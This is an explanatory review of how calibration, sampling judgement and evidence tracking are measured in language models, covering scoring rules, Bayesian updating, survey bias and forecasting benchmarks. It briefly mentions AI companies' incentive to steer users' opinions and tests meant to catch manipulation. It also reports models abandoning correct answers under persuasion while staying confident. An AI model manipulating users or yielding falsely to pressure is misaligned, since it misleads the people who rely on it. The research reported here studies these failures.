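# Calibration, sample bias and evidence tracking in language models

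## The three abilities and how they are scored

Sound reasoning under uncertainty requires three abilities, which are calibration, sampling judgement and evidence tracking. Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often claims are true, so about 80% of the claims to which a calibrated forecaster gives an 80% probability are true. Sampling judgement is the ability to notice when a sample does not represent the population it came from, as when mostly angry customers answer a survey. Evidence tracking means changing one's mind by the right amount when evidence arrives, and not at all when the new evidence only repeats the old. Psychologists and statisticians studied these abilities in people long before anyone tested them in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

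A reasoner can have any one of these abilities without the others. A weather forecaster whose 80% forecasts come true four times in five may still treat a poll of a website's visitors as a poll of the whole country. A statistician who spots that mistake may be wildly overconfident about history. Someone who is good at both may still hear one rumour from three friends and count it as three pieces of evidence. The definitions below show why a language model's good result on a test of one ability doesn't establish that it has good judgement in general.

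### Why researchers test for them

Forethought is a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI. Its *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a suite of "epistemic virtue evals", open tests of how honestly and carefully AI systems reason, with public rankings. Forethought argues that developers tend to improve what they can measure, so they need a measure of good reasoning to train towards. It also argues that companies have a commercial motive to hold their users' attention, and later perhaps to steer their opinions, and that a test that caught subtle manipulation would counteract these motives. Finally, people could choose systems by their scores, though Forethought expects few ordinary users to look the scores up and has journalists and other opinion leaders in mind. Forethought's earlier essay, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), adds that a good benchmark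 can inspire work to beat it for a long time.

The virtues on the 2025 list are calibration, clarity, precision, and freedom from bias, sycophancy and manipulation, but not sampling judgement or evidence tracking. The closest match is a separate sketch of a tool that would trace claims to their origins and detect problems such as circular citations. The reasons for testing calibration also apply to the two missing abilities. For example, an adviser that honestly reports probabilities based on an unrepresentative sample will mislead people who cannot see the sample.

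Few developers publish even calibration scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine had results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figure, although OpenAI had reported one for GPT-4 years earlier. Accuracy scores are not a substitute, because models with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) introduced *KalshiBench*, a set of prediction-market questions with known outcomes, on which models of similar accuracy differed threefold in calibration error. Shao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, tested search agents, which look things up before answering, on separate skills such as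 judging whether they have enough evidence to answer. The tests found weaknesses that final-answer scores alone had missed.

### Scoring stated confidence

Every calibration score needs two inputs for each answer: how confident the model was and whether the answer was right. Confidence can be measured from the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text it produces, from whether it hedges or declines to answer, or from the number it gives when asked how sure it is, called its stated confidence. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress, a model can do well on one of these signals and badly on another, so a calibration result means little unless you know which signal the researchers scored.

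The oldest of the scores comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to announce anything other than what they believed. In its present form, for questions with two outcomes, let p be the stated probability and let y be 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Then, over N answers,

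Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 90% confidence every time and gets 70 right. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25. Stating 50% every time would also score 0.25. Stating 70% every time would score 0.21, the best possible score for a constant confidence on these answers.

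The reason is a small piece of algebra. If the true chance of being right is q and the model states p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term does not depend on what the model states. The second is zero only when p = q, so honest reporting gives the best expected score. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) define a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution it believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, but many reasonable-looking scores are not. One example is the absolute difference between p and y, without squaring. If the true chance is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.42 for stating 70%, 0.34 for stating 90%, and 0.30 for stating 100%, so a model trained on this score would learn to overstate its confidence.

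Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the match between confidence and accuracy directly. One sorts the answers into groups with similar stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size n:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |share right − average confidence|

The model that stated 90% and got 70 of 100 answers right has an ECE of 0.20. If it stated 70% for every answer, its ECE would fall to zero, but its user still couldn't tell which 30 answers to distrust. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can push it towards zero just by predicting its overall accuracy, and that the value depends on how one groups the answers. The open benchmark epistemic·bench, which measures qualities close to those on Forethought's list, scores calibration as one minus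 the ECE on 30 multiple-choice questions, so a model that stated its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer would get full marks. With only 30 questions, chance alone can easily move a model's accuracy by seven percentage points.

A model that always reports 70% confidence lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as the chance of winning a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half a win. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Only the order of the confidences matters, so a model can inflate them all without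 changing its AUROC, as long as their order stays the same.

The table extends the example to four models that each get 70 of 100 questions right.

| Stated confidence | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 100 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 70% on all 100 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 60 questions (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 99% on the same 60, 95% on the same 40 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.79 |

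The Brier score combines the two properties. The model in the last row has the worst score of the four because its confidence values are so far off, even though they separate its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well. *EpiCaR* (2026) lists the three terms that statisticians split the score into: a calibration term, a resolution term for how far accuracy varies between confidence groups, and an uncertainty term that depends only on overall accuracy. Uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in every row. For the first model, the calibration term adds 0.2² = 0.04. For the third, the calibration term is zero and resolution subtracts 0.06, which gives a score of 0.15.

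Brier already used a constant forecast as a baseline. In a set of ten forecasts from his paper, rain fell three times, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42. His scale adds the error for rain to the error for no rain, which doubles today's figure, so his 0.42 corresponds to the 0.21 in the second row. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, and the improvement comes from telling wet days from dry ones. Gneiting and Raftery note that forecasts that only repeat the long-run frequency are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they are seldom close to 0 or 1.

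Language models produce both kinds of mismatch. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with two other signals, one from the model's internal states and one from the consensus in its behaviour. The ECEs were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to tell apart, but the consensus signal had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The pooled figures are based on somewhat different questions for each signal. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) found a mismatch like the one in the table's second row. When trained with few labelled examples, a model could reach a low ECE by keeping its confidence near its average accuracy, while its AUROC stayed poor.

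A model can rank hypotheses well but give them inaccurate probabilities, as a biology benchmark shows. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 96,000 hypotheses about drugs, genes and traits, half of them supported by a direct experiment that the model does not see. The model reads up to 16 related experimental results and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked supported hypotheses above unsupported ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752. But within the margin of error, their Brier scores were no better than 0.25, the score for stating 50% every time. The models were mostly underconfident, since hypotheses were true more often than their stated probabilities implied.

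### Evidence in odds form

A constant 50% on that benchmark is perfectly calibrated and ignores every experiment. To score the use of evidence one needs a standard for how far a belief should move, and Bayes' rule supplies it. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

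The prior is the belief before the evidence, and the posterior is the belief after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a hypothesis has a prior of 0.5, hence odds of 1, and a source's reports are right 65% of the time whether the hypothesis is true or false. A report in favour has a likelihood ratio of 0.65 / 0.35, about 1.86, and the posterior is 0.65. Three independent reports in favour multiply the odds by 1.86 three times, to about 6.4, for a posterior of about 0.865. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, their content would be the same whether or not the hypothesis is true, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the posterior stays at 0.65.

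Dependent evidence, meaning reports that share a source, often falls between these cases. Suppose there is an even chance that a second reporter repeated the first. The second report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.825 / 0.675, about 1.22, and the posterior after both is 0.69, compared with 0.78 for two independent reports. Working out where a report came from takes more skill than the multiplication.

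Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The weight of evidence is the change in the log-odds, often measured in decibans (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio). One report from the 65% source adds 2.7 decibans, three independent reports add 8.1, and a copy adds nothing. The weight does not depend on the starting belief, so a reasoner can track evidence perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. For example, a reasoner who starts at 0.9 when 0.5 was warranted, and then correctly adds 2.7 decibans for one report, ends at 0.94 instead of 0.65.

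Igoe and colleagues used this to score updates separately from forecasts. They revealed the results one at a time, recorded how many decibans the model moved after each, and checked how many decibans the actual outcomes warranted. The slope of warranted movement against the model's movement is 1 for updates of the right size and below 1 for a model that overreacts. Every model they tested had a slope below 1. A model they had trained on the task themselves had the best Brier score and AUROC of all, but a slope of only 0.41. If such a model moves 10 decibans on one result, from 50% to 91%, the result warranted about 4 decibans on average, or a move to 72%. Oversized updates in opposite directions can partly cancel, so the final forecast may still be good.

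### Samples that misrepresent the whole

Applying Bayes' rule correctly to a bad sample can still give a wrong answer. A company surveys all 1,000 of its customers, 600 of whom are satisfied. If 10% of the satisfied customers and 30% of the dissatisfied ones reply, the company receives 60 favourable replies and 120 unfavourable ones. Only 33% of the replies are favourable, although 60% of the customers are satisfied. This is selection bias, which arises when the way cases enter a sample is related to the thing being estimated. A model that treated the 180 replies as a random sample would confidently conclude that most customers are dissatisfied, even if it did every later calculation correctly.

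A larger survey with the same reply rates does not correct the bias. If 100,000 customers are surveyed, 18,000 reply, and 33% of the replies are still favourable. The usual margin of error around that wrong figure shrinks from about 7 percentage points to 0.7.

Knowing how people came to reply helps, and working in odds shows how much one needs to know. The true odds of satisfaction are 600 to 400, or 1.5. Satisfied customers are a third as likely to reply, so the odds among the replies are 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5. Someone who knows that ratio can multiply 0.5 by 3 to get back to odds of 1.5, or 60%, without knowing either reply rate. Someone who suspects only that unhappy customers are between one and three times as likely to reply should conclude that satisfaction is between 33% and 60%. Good sampling judgement often produces a wider range like this one rather than a corrected figure.

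Large surveys have failed in this way. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared two American surveys from 2021 with the record of first doses against COVID-19. One, run through Facebook, drew about 250,000 responses a week, and the other, from the Census Bureau, drew 75,000 per wave. In May they overestimated uptake by 17 and 14 percentage points respectively, according to a summary from Jesus College, Oxford. India offers a sharper comparison because its two surveys differed so much in size. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports an average error of 37% for a survey with a median sample of 25,000, against 14% for a designed survey of 2,700, which was more accurate because of how its respondents were selected.

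No score for sampling judgement is as widely accepted as the Brier score. A tester who knows the whole population can compare a model's estimate with the true value, or can present sound and unsound samples and count how often the model objects to each. Both counts are necessary because a model that always warns of bias will catch every unsound sample, but its warnings, like a constant forecast of 70%, don't distinguish one case from another.

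### Ability and imitation

A good score could come from imitation rather than a trained ability. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, has been trained on text in which people are sure about capital cities and unsure about share prices. It could reproduce their tone and look tolerably calibrated on both subjects. This is imitated confidence, which depends on how people write about such questions rather than on the model's accuracy or the evidence it has been given. Later training can add other habits, such as often saying 70%. Three kinds of result would distinguish a trained ability from this kind of imitation.

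One of the abilities is to give confidence that follows the model's own accuracy, even where that accuracy doesn't match what people find hard. If two models differ in how often they get a type of question right, their confidence on it should differ too, even though both were trained on much the same human writing. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give an example of confidence that follows accuracy only weakly. They trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibration as well as for right answers. Its ECE fell during training, but its AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1% from an easier set of mathematics problems to a harder one, while its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

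Another sign is transfer to new kinds of question, though it is weaker than it looks if one checks only calibration. Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two of their three areas of biology and tested it on the third, where its calibration carried over but its discrimination did not. They had balanced all three areas so that half the hypotheses were true, and they acknowledge that this may explain the result, since a model that had only learned to centre its numbers on 50% would have passed the calibration check. A convincing test needs new questions with a different share of true answers, and a check that the model still gives true answers higher confidence than false ones.

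The third ability is updating by the right amount when only the evidence in the prompt changes. This is the hardest of the three to pass through tone alone, because Bayes' rule fixes the answer in advance. Given three independent reports from the 65% source, the model should state about 86%. If the tester changes one line so that the second and third reporters are quoting the first, the model should state 65%.

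## Stated confidence compared with answers and outcomes

Most published evidence on calibration in language models comes from scored question sets, on subjects from trivia to elections. Their weakness is that choosing a different confidence signal can reverse the conclusion about the same answers.

### Ways to obtain a confidence

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. Token confidence uses these probabilities directly. If a model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. Long answers nearly always score low on this measure, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.6 here.

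Asking for a stated confidence works with any chatbot, including commercial ones whose owners do not reveal token probabilities. P(True), a method between stated confidence and token probabilities, asks the model whether a proposed answer is true or false and reads the probability of the token for "true".

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from agreement among samples, without asking the model to assess itself. They put the same question to the model ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If seven runs end in the same answer, that answer gets a confidence of 70%. This method requires ten runs instead of one.

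*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) examined T5, BART and GPT-2 and found their probabilities badly calibrated on question answering. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) found better calibration in models with up to 52 billion parameters, nearly all of them base models. When the models answered by picking from lettered options, the largest models' probabilities matched their accuracy well. The letters matter because without them the probability of a right answer is split among "Washington", "George Washington" and every other way of putting it. Calibration also improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt.

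The result depended heavily on the format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and the model chose that option too rarely even after 20 examples. A model may be able to compare concrete options but not judge whether any of them is right. P(True) had a similar weakness, because without examples the models gave most of their own answers a probability near 50%. With examples they were reasonably calibrated, and seeing five of their own attempts further improved their judgments of short answers.

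Kadavath and colleagues also trained the models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. After training on trivia, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. On arithmetic, which it had not trained on, the AUROC was higher, at 0.928, but the Brier score was a mediocre 0.194. Adding arithmetic to the training lowered the Brier score to 0.042. So discrimination carried over to the new subject but calibration did not, the reverse of what Igoe and colleagues found in biology. Neither carried over to a story-completion test, where the AUROC was 0.606 and the Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50%.

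### The same answers under different measurements

Comparisons of token confidence with stated confidence have long given conflicting results about which is better. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show one way this can happen. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of short questions, which gives 20 combinations. They kept every answer, its stated confidence and its marking fixed, and varied only the text that preceded the answer when they read its token probabilities. This text was either the bare question or the full prompt under which the model had produced the answer, including the request for a probability.

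For the same answers, token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.568 when measured with the bare question and 0.757 with the full prompt. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both comparisons, which was higher than token confidence with the bare question but lower than token confidence with the full prompt.

Average token confidence rose from 0.149 with the bare question to 0.732 with the full prompt. It was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question and above accuracy in all 20 with the full prompt. ECE barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, because the severe underconfidence and the severe overconfidence that replaced it happened to be about the same size on average.

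Most of the change came from the instruction. Adding a request for a short guess, with no mention of confidence, removed the AUROC advantage of stated confidence. Two research groups could therefore both report "token probabilities without a confidence prompt" and get different results. Kim and Kang recommend publishing the full prompt and measuring token confidence with the prompt the system will use in practice. Their main tests cover small open models and short English answers, though the shift also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters.

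Stated confidence also changes with the wording of the request. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found it sensitive to wording, though less so in larger models. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two similar wordings on 100 questions and found that, for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, confidence under one wording correlated with confidence under the other at 0.84 to 0.88. This suggests that both wordings rank the answers similarly, but it is weaker evidence that calibration is stable, because the correlation would be the same if one wording raised every confidence by ten points.

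### Hard questions and easy questions

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on difficult tests and often underconfident on easy ones. This hard-easy effect can arise without vanity if people's confidence changes less than their accuracy from one test to another. Suppose someone reports 60% confidence on a test where they get 50% right, and 80% on one where they get 90% right. They are overconfident on the hard test and underconfident on the easy one, but their average confidence of 70% matches their average accuracy.

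Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, looked for the effect in 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They preregistered the study, committing to their analyses in advance. The models answered six sets of questions and gave probabilities for their answers. On average they stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and when judging whether a given answer was made up. Apart from the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, they were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

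These sets differ in much more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test in which almost nothing except difficulty varies. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability for any guess and the highest probability that any guess could achieve, so the difficulty of each question is known exactly. Guessing within 20 years is easy for a man who has already reached 80, while guessing within one year is nearly hopeless given only the person's sex.

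The models' average stated confidence was 34.2% for the one-year range, where the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, their average stated confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

LifeEval also separates accuracy from calibration unusually well, because the models' guesses were about equally good. The five models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored 54.2% on average, and the six ordinary chat models scored 52.8%. A perfect guesser would have scored 56.8%. But the reasoning models were much better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the chat models.

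The models differed in how far their confidence fell as the questions got harder. Michael and colleagues regressed overconfidence on difficulty. A model that guesses well but never changes its confidence has a slope of 1, because each added point of difficulty adds a point of overconfidence. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, with an average confidence of 79.8%. The slope averaged 0.732 for the chat models and 0.168 for the reasoning models. The chat models also stated their confidence as a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models.

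The reasoning itself may not explain the difference, since the chat group contains several smaller and older models. The life tables are public, so some models may have learned them in training. That would help explain good guesses, but it would hardly explain a stated 34% where the tables imply 10%. A problem with the other question sets is that the researchers kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut the law school puzzles from 230 to 86.

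### A random baseline and a flat one

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private, so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter are spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. A quarter are calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer, and a quarter concern the exact words of well-known books. The rest are unknowable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen models answered every question three times and gave a probability each time.

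Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

The random baseline is harder to beat than it sounds. The model in the earlier example that always stated 70%, and was right 70% of the time, had a Brier score of 0.21, which is worse than the guesser's. The guesser scores better because it states low confidence and is usually wrong. A fairer comparison for each model is a(1 − a), the score it would get by always stating its average accuracy, a. The table adds this figure to results from ffrench-Constant and colleagues.

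| | Right answers | Brier score | Score for always stating own accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
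| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro owes much of its tied top score to being right more often. Its stated confidence improves on the flat figure by 0.04, compared with 0.08 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.10 for the volunteer. Claude Opus 4.1 did not beat the random baseline, but its confidence was still informative. A user of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done much better to ignore its stated confidence and assume 55% every time.

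Comparing Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the problem with relying on ECE. Sonnet has the lower ECE, so it looks better calibrated, but Opus has the better Brier score and improves more on its flat figure. Opus's stated confidence is further from its actual accuracy but more useful for deciding which answers to trust.

In an extreme case, ECE favours a model whose stated confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 questions right and states 80% every time. Model B also gets 80 right, but it states 95% on 75 questions, of which it gets 69 right, and 60% on the other 25, of which it gets 11 right. ECE ranks A first, with zero against about 0.06 for B, although B has the better Brier score (0.12 against 0.16) and AUROC (0.78 against 0.5). A's ECE is zero only because the 80% it always states happens to match its accuracy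 on these questions. If the next 100 questions are harder and A gets only 50 right, its ECE rises to 0.30 even though it still states 80% every time.

### Long answers and longer conversations

The questions so far have short answers. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) studied longer ones in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. They worried about this coincidence because many of the models they tested gave nearly the same confidence to everything. They collected 685,000 answers with written-out reasoning to scientific and mathematical questions from up to 20 open models. On the hardest set, the answers averaged about 2,400 tokens. The researchers applied four confidence measures to the same stored answers, so differences between the measures could not come from differences between the answers.

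Three of the four methods failed. Stated confidence clustered on a few high values whether or not the answer was right, though OpenAI's open reasoning models did a little better on hard questions. P(True) was mostly close to 1. The other failed method scores each token and multiplies the scores together, which lowers confidence as the answer gets longer. At 0.99 per token, a 500-token answer gets a confidence of 0.7%.

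Only agreement among ten samples was well calibrated, on hard and easy sets alike. Müller and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a single run may commit early to one line of reasoning and then express high confidence in it, whereas ten runs can reveal that the model might have followed a different one. A model that makes the same mistake ten times still gets full confidence by this measure. Agreement also requires answers that can be sorted into "same" and "different". The study compared final numbers and multiple-choice options, so each answer, though long, received a single mark. The results therefore don't show whether a model can identify the doubtful sentences in a long report.

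A model's confidence can also become less well calibrated during a conversation. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration before and after a message that tries to talk the model out of its answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, one such message raised the ECE of token confidence by 10 to 20 percentage points, depending on the question set. On trivia, it rose from 6% to 26%, and the ECE of stated confidence rose from 22% to 42%.

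Accuracy and calibration worsened together. The models switched from right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse, and their confidence did not fall to match. In about 24% of the conversations in which confidence rose, the model had just switched from a right answer to a wrong one. These are small models under deliberate pressure, and the size of the effect varied. For Gemma 2 9B on one of the sets, the ECE of stated confidence was already 48% and did not rise further. Still, calibration measured on single questions is weak evidence of how well calibrated a model will be five messages into an argument.

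### Forecasts of undecided events

Forecasting contests ask about events that have not yet happened, such as a future election, so a model cannot have memorised the answers during training, as it may have with trivia questions. They also allow direct comparison with skilled people.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. A program generates its dataset questions, which are about future values of time series such as share prices. In 2025, the best model in the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable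 from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, by the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

However, the human forecasts date from 2024, and the newer systems answered different questions. The benchmark adjusts for question difficulty to compare them. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that this is an extrapolation, not a direct contest. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' company and has an interest in the comparison, but the institute lists the same caveat and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

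Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has professionals and bots answer the same questions at the same time, so their results can be compared directly. In spring 2026, it compared the median forecast of ten professionals with that of the ten best bots on 99 questions, hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots. On a scale where zero means equal performance, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A year earlier they had scored −20. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the bots scored −0.26 in the summer round, again too close to zero to show which group was better. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots, for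 the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

These results show that the best systems forecast about as well as very good human forecasters. They are weaker evidence about calibration, because both contests rank entrants by a single score that rewards calibration and discrimination together. Calibration is even harder to assess on market questions, since entrants may see the current market price. A system that copied the price would be as well calibrated as the market without any judgement of its own. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it.

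Some evidence concerns calibration alone. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, among the winners in Metaculus's autumn 2025 survey of bot makers, capping forecasts at a maximum and minimum was the habit most strongly associated with a better result. A cap improves the expected score only if near-certain forecasts are wrong more often than their probabilities imply, so the association suggests overconfidence at the extremes. However, this is only a correlation, and careful developers may both cap their forecasts and do other things well. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI firm Preseen, also lists occasional overconfidence among the flaws of current systems.

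Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tests which parts of a single forecasting system matter. The system searches the web for up to ten steps, and at each step it writes down a probability, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. Murphy ran it on 400 ForecastBench questions from late 2025 whose outcomes were already known. He used models whose training data ended earlier and filtered later information out of the search results, but an audit still flagged 1.5% of the remaining results as containing later information.

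Performance is measured on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one that always says 50% scores 50. The system scored 73.3. A baseline with no language model, which used the market price when available and historical frequencies otherwise, scored 69.9. Most of the reliable gain came on dataset questions. On market questions, the system's advantage over the price was within the margin of error, which agrees with *The copier line*. Murphy also tried the standard correction for miscalibration, a formula that stretches or shrinks all the forecasts after they are made. It did not clearly improve the overall score of the main model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Such a formula could correct uniform overconfidence or underconfidence, so the remaining errors probably have a different pattern.

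Murphy then tested whether the system should revise its probability in words or by Bayes' rule. On 80 questions, both methods received the same search results in the same order. In the Bayes' rule version, Gemini 3 Flash gave each result two ratings from 0 to 10, one for how typical it would be if the event were going to happen and one for how typical it would be if the event were not. The system added 0.5 to each rating to avoid dividing by zero, then divided the first by the second to get the likelihood ratio. Ratings of 8 and 4 give 8.5 / 4.5, or about 1.9, which would move a forecast from 50% to 65%.

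Search results overlap, so multiplying all the ratios would count some evidence more than once. Murphy therefore raised each ratio to a power below 1. The best-performing version used a power of 0.35, with which the same pair of ratings moved the forecast only to 56%.

| | Brier Index | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting forecast, no evidence | 63.1 | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Best formula version | 65.7 | 0.117 | 0.103 |
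| Updating in words | 70.4 | 0.088 | 0.083 |

Updating in words performed better than the formula, even though Murphy had chosen the exponent that suited the formula best on these same questions. The differences in ECE are small for so few questions, so the advantage probably lies mainly in telling likely events from unlikely ones. Bayes' rule can only be as good as the likelihood ratios put into it, so this result is not an argument against the rule. When Murphy asked the model for the log-ratio directly, the answers were inflated and often pointed in the wrong direction.

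A forecast can also score better even when its verbal updates are disorderly. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. In one run, the forecast went from 50% to 5%, then rose to 65% and stayed there for seven steps. At the last step it fell to 28% without any new search result, because the model concluded from earlier results that the site's maps were static images that take years to change. The site did not adopt the name, and this run was the best of five. Under Bayes' rule, however, the forecast should have moved one step earlier, when a search turned up the static maps.

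### What question sets leave out

A calibration figure depends on the questions as well as the model. The 9-point overconfidence in the study by Michael and colleagues would have been larger with more logic puzzles and smaller with more science trivia, and with enough easy questions it would have become underconfidence. Hard questions don't always produce overconfidence, since models are underconfident on some difficult material, such as the biological hypotheses of Igoe and colleagues. In forecasting, Murphy attributes 62% of the variation in performance to differences between questions. Correcting for difficulty can also mislead. *The copier line* points out that the superforecasters' published index on ForecastBench fell by 4.7 points in four months while their underlying score stayed the same, because the reference point for the scale had moved.

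Marked answers also don't show why a model's stated confidence is right or wrong. On the unknowable questions in ConfidenceBench, the better models usually stated 25%, which the prompt had told them means guessing at random among four options. They were right much more often than one time in four, perhaps because some options were likelier than others. A model would produce this pattern if it recognised the type of question and gave the number that goes with it, or if it looked for clues and underrated them.

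Distinguishing such explanations requires changing something and checking whether stated confidence changes too. Kim and Kang did this by supplying the answers themselves. On trivia questions, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the standard form raised stated confidence by 11 points. Stated confidence differed by less than 6 points between a correct answer and another model's plausible wrong one. The standard form was also much closer to how the models themselves write, which suggests that some of their confidence reflects familiar wording rather than correctness.

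Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model trained to predict its own success had only learned which questions are hard for models in general. They took two models of similar ability with different training data and had each predict both its own results and the other's. Each was slightly better at predicting its own, which shared difficulty cannot explain.

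## Belief updating where the right answer can be calculated

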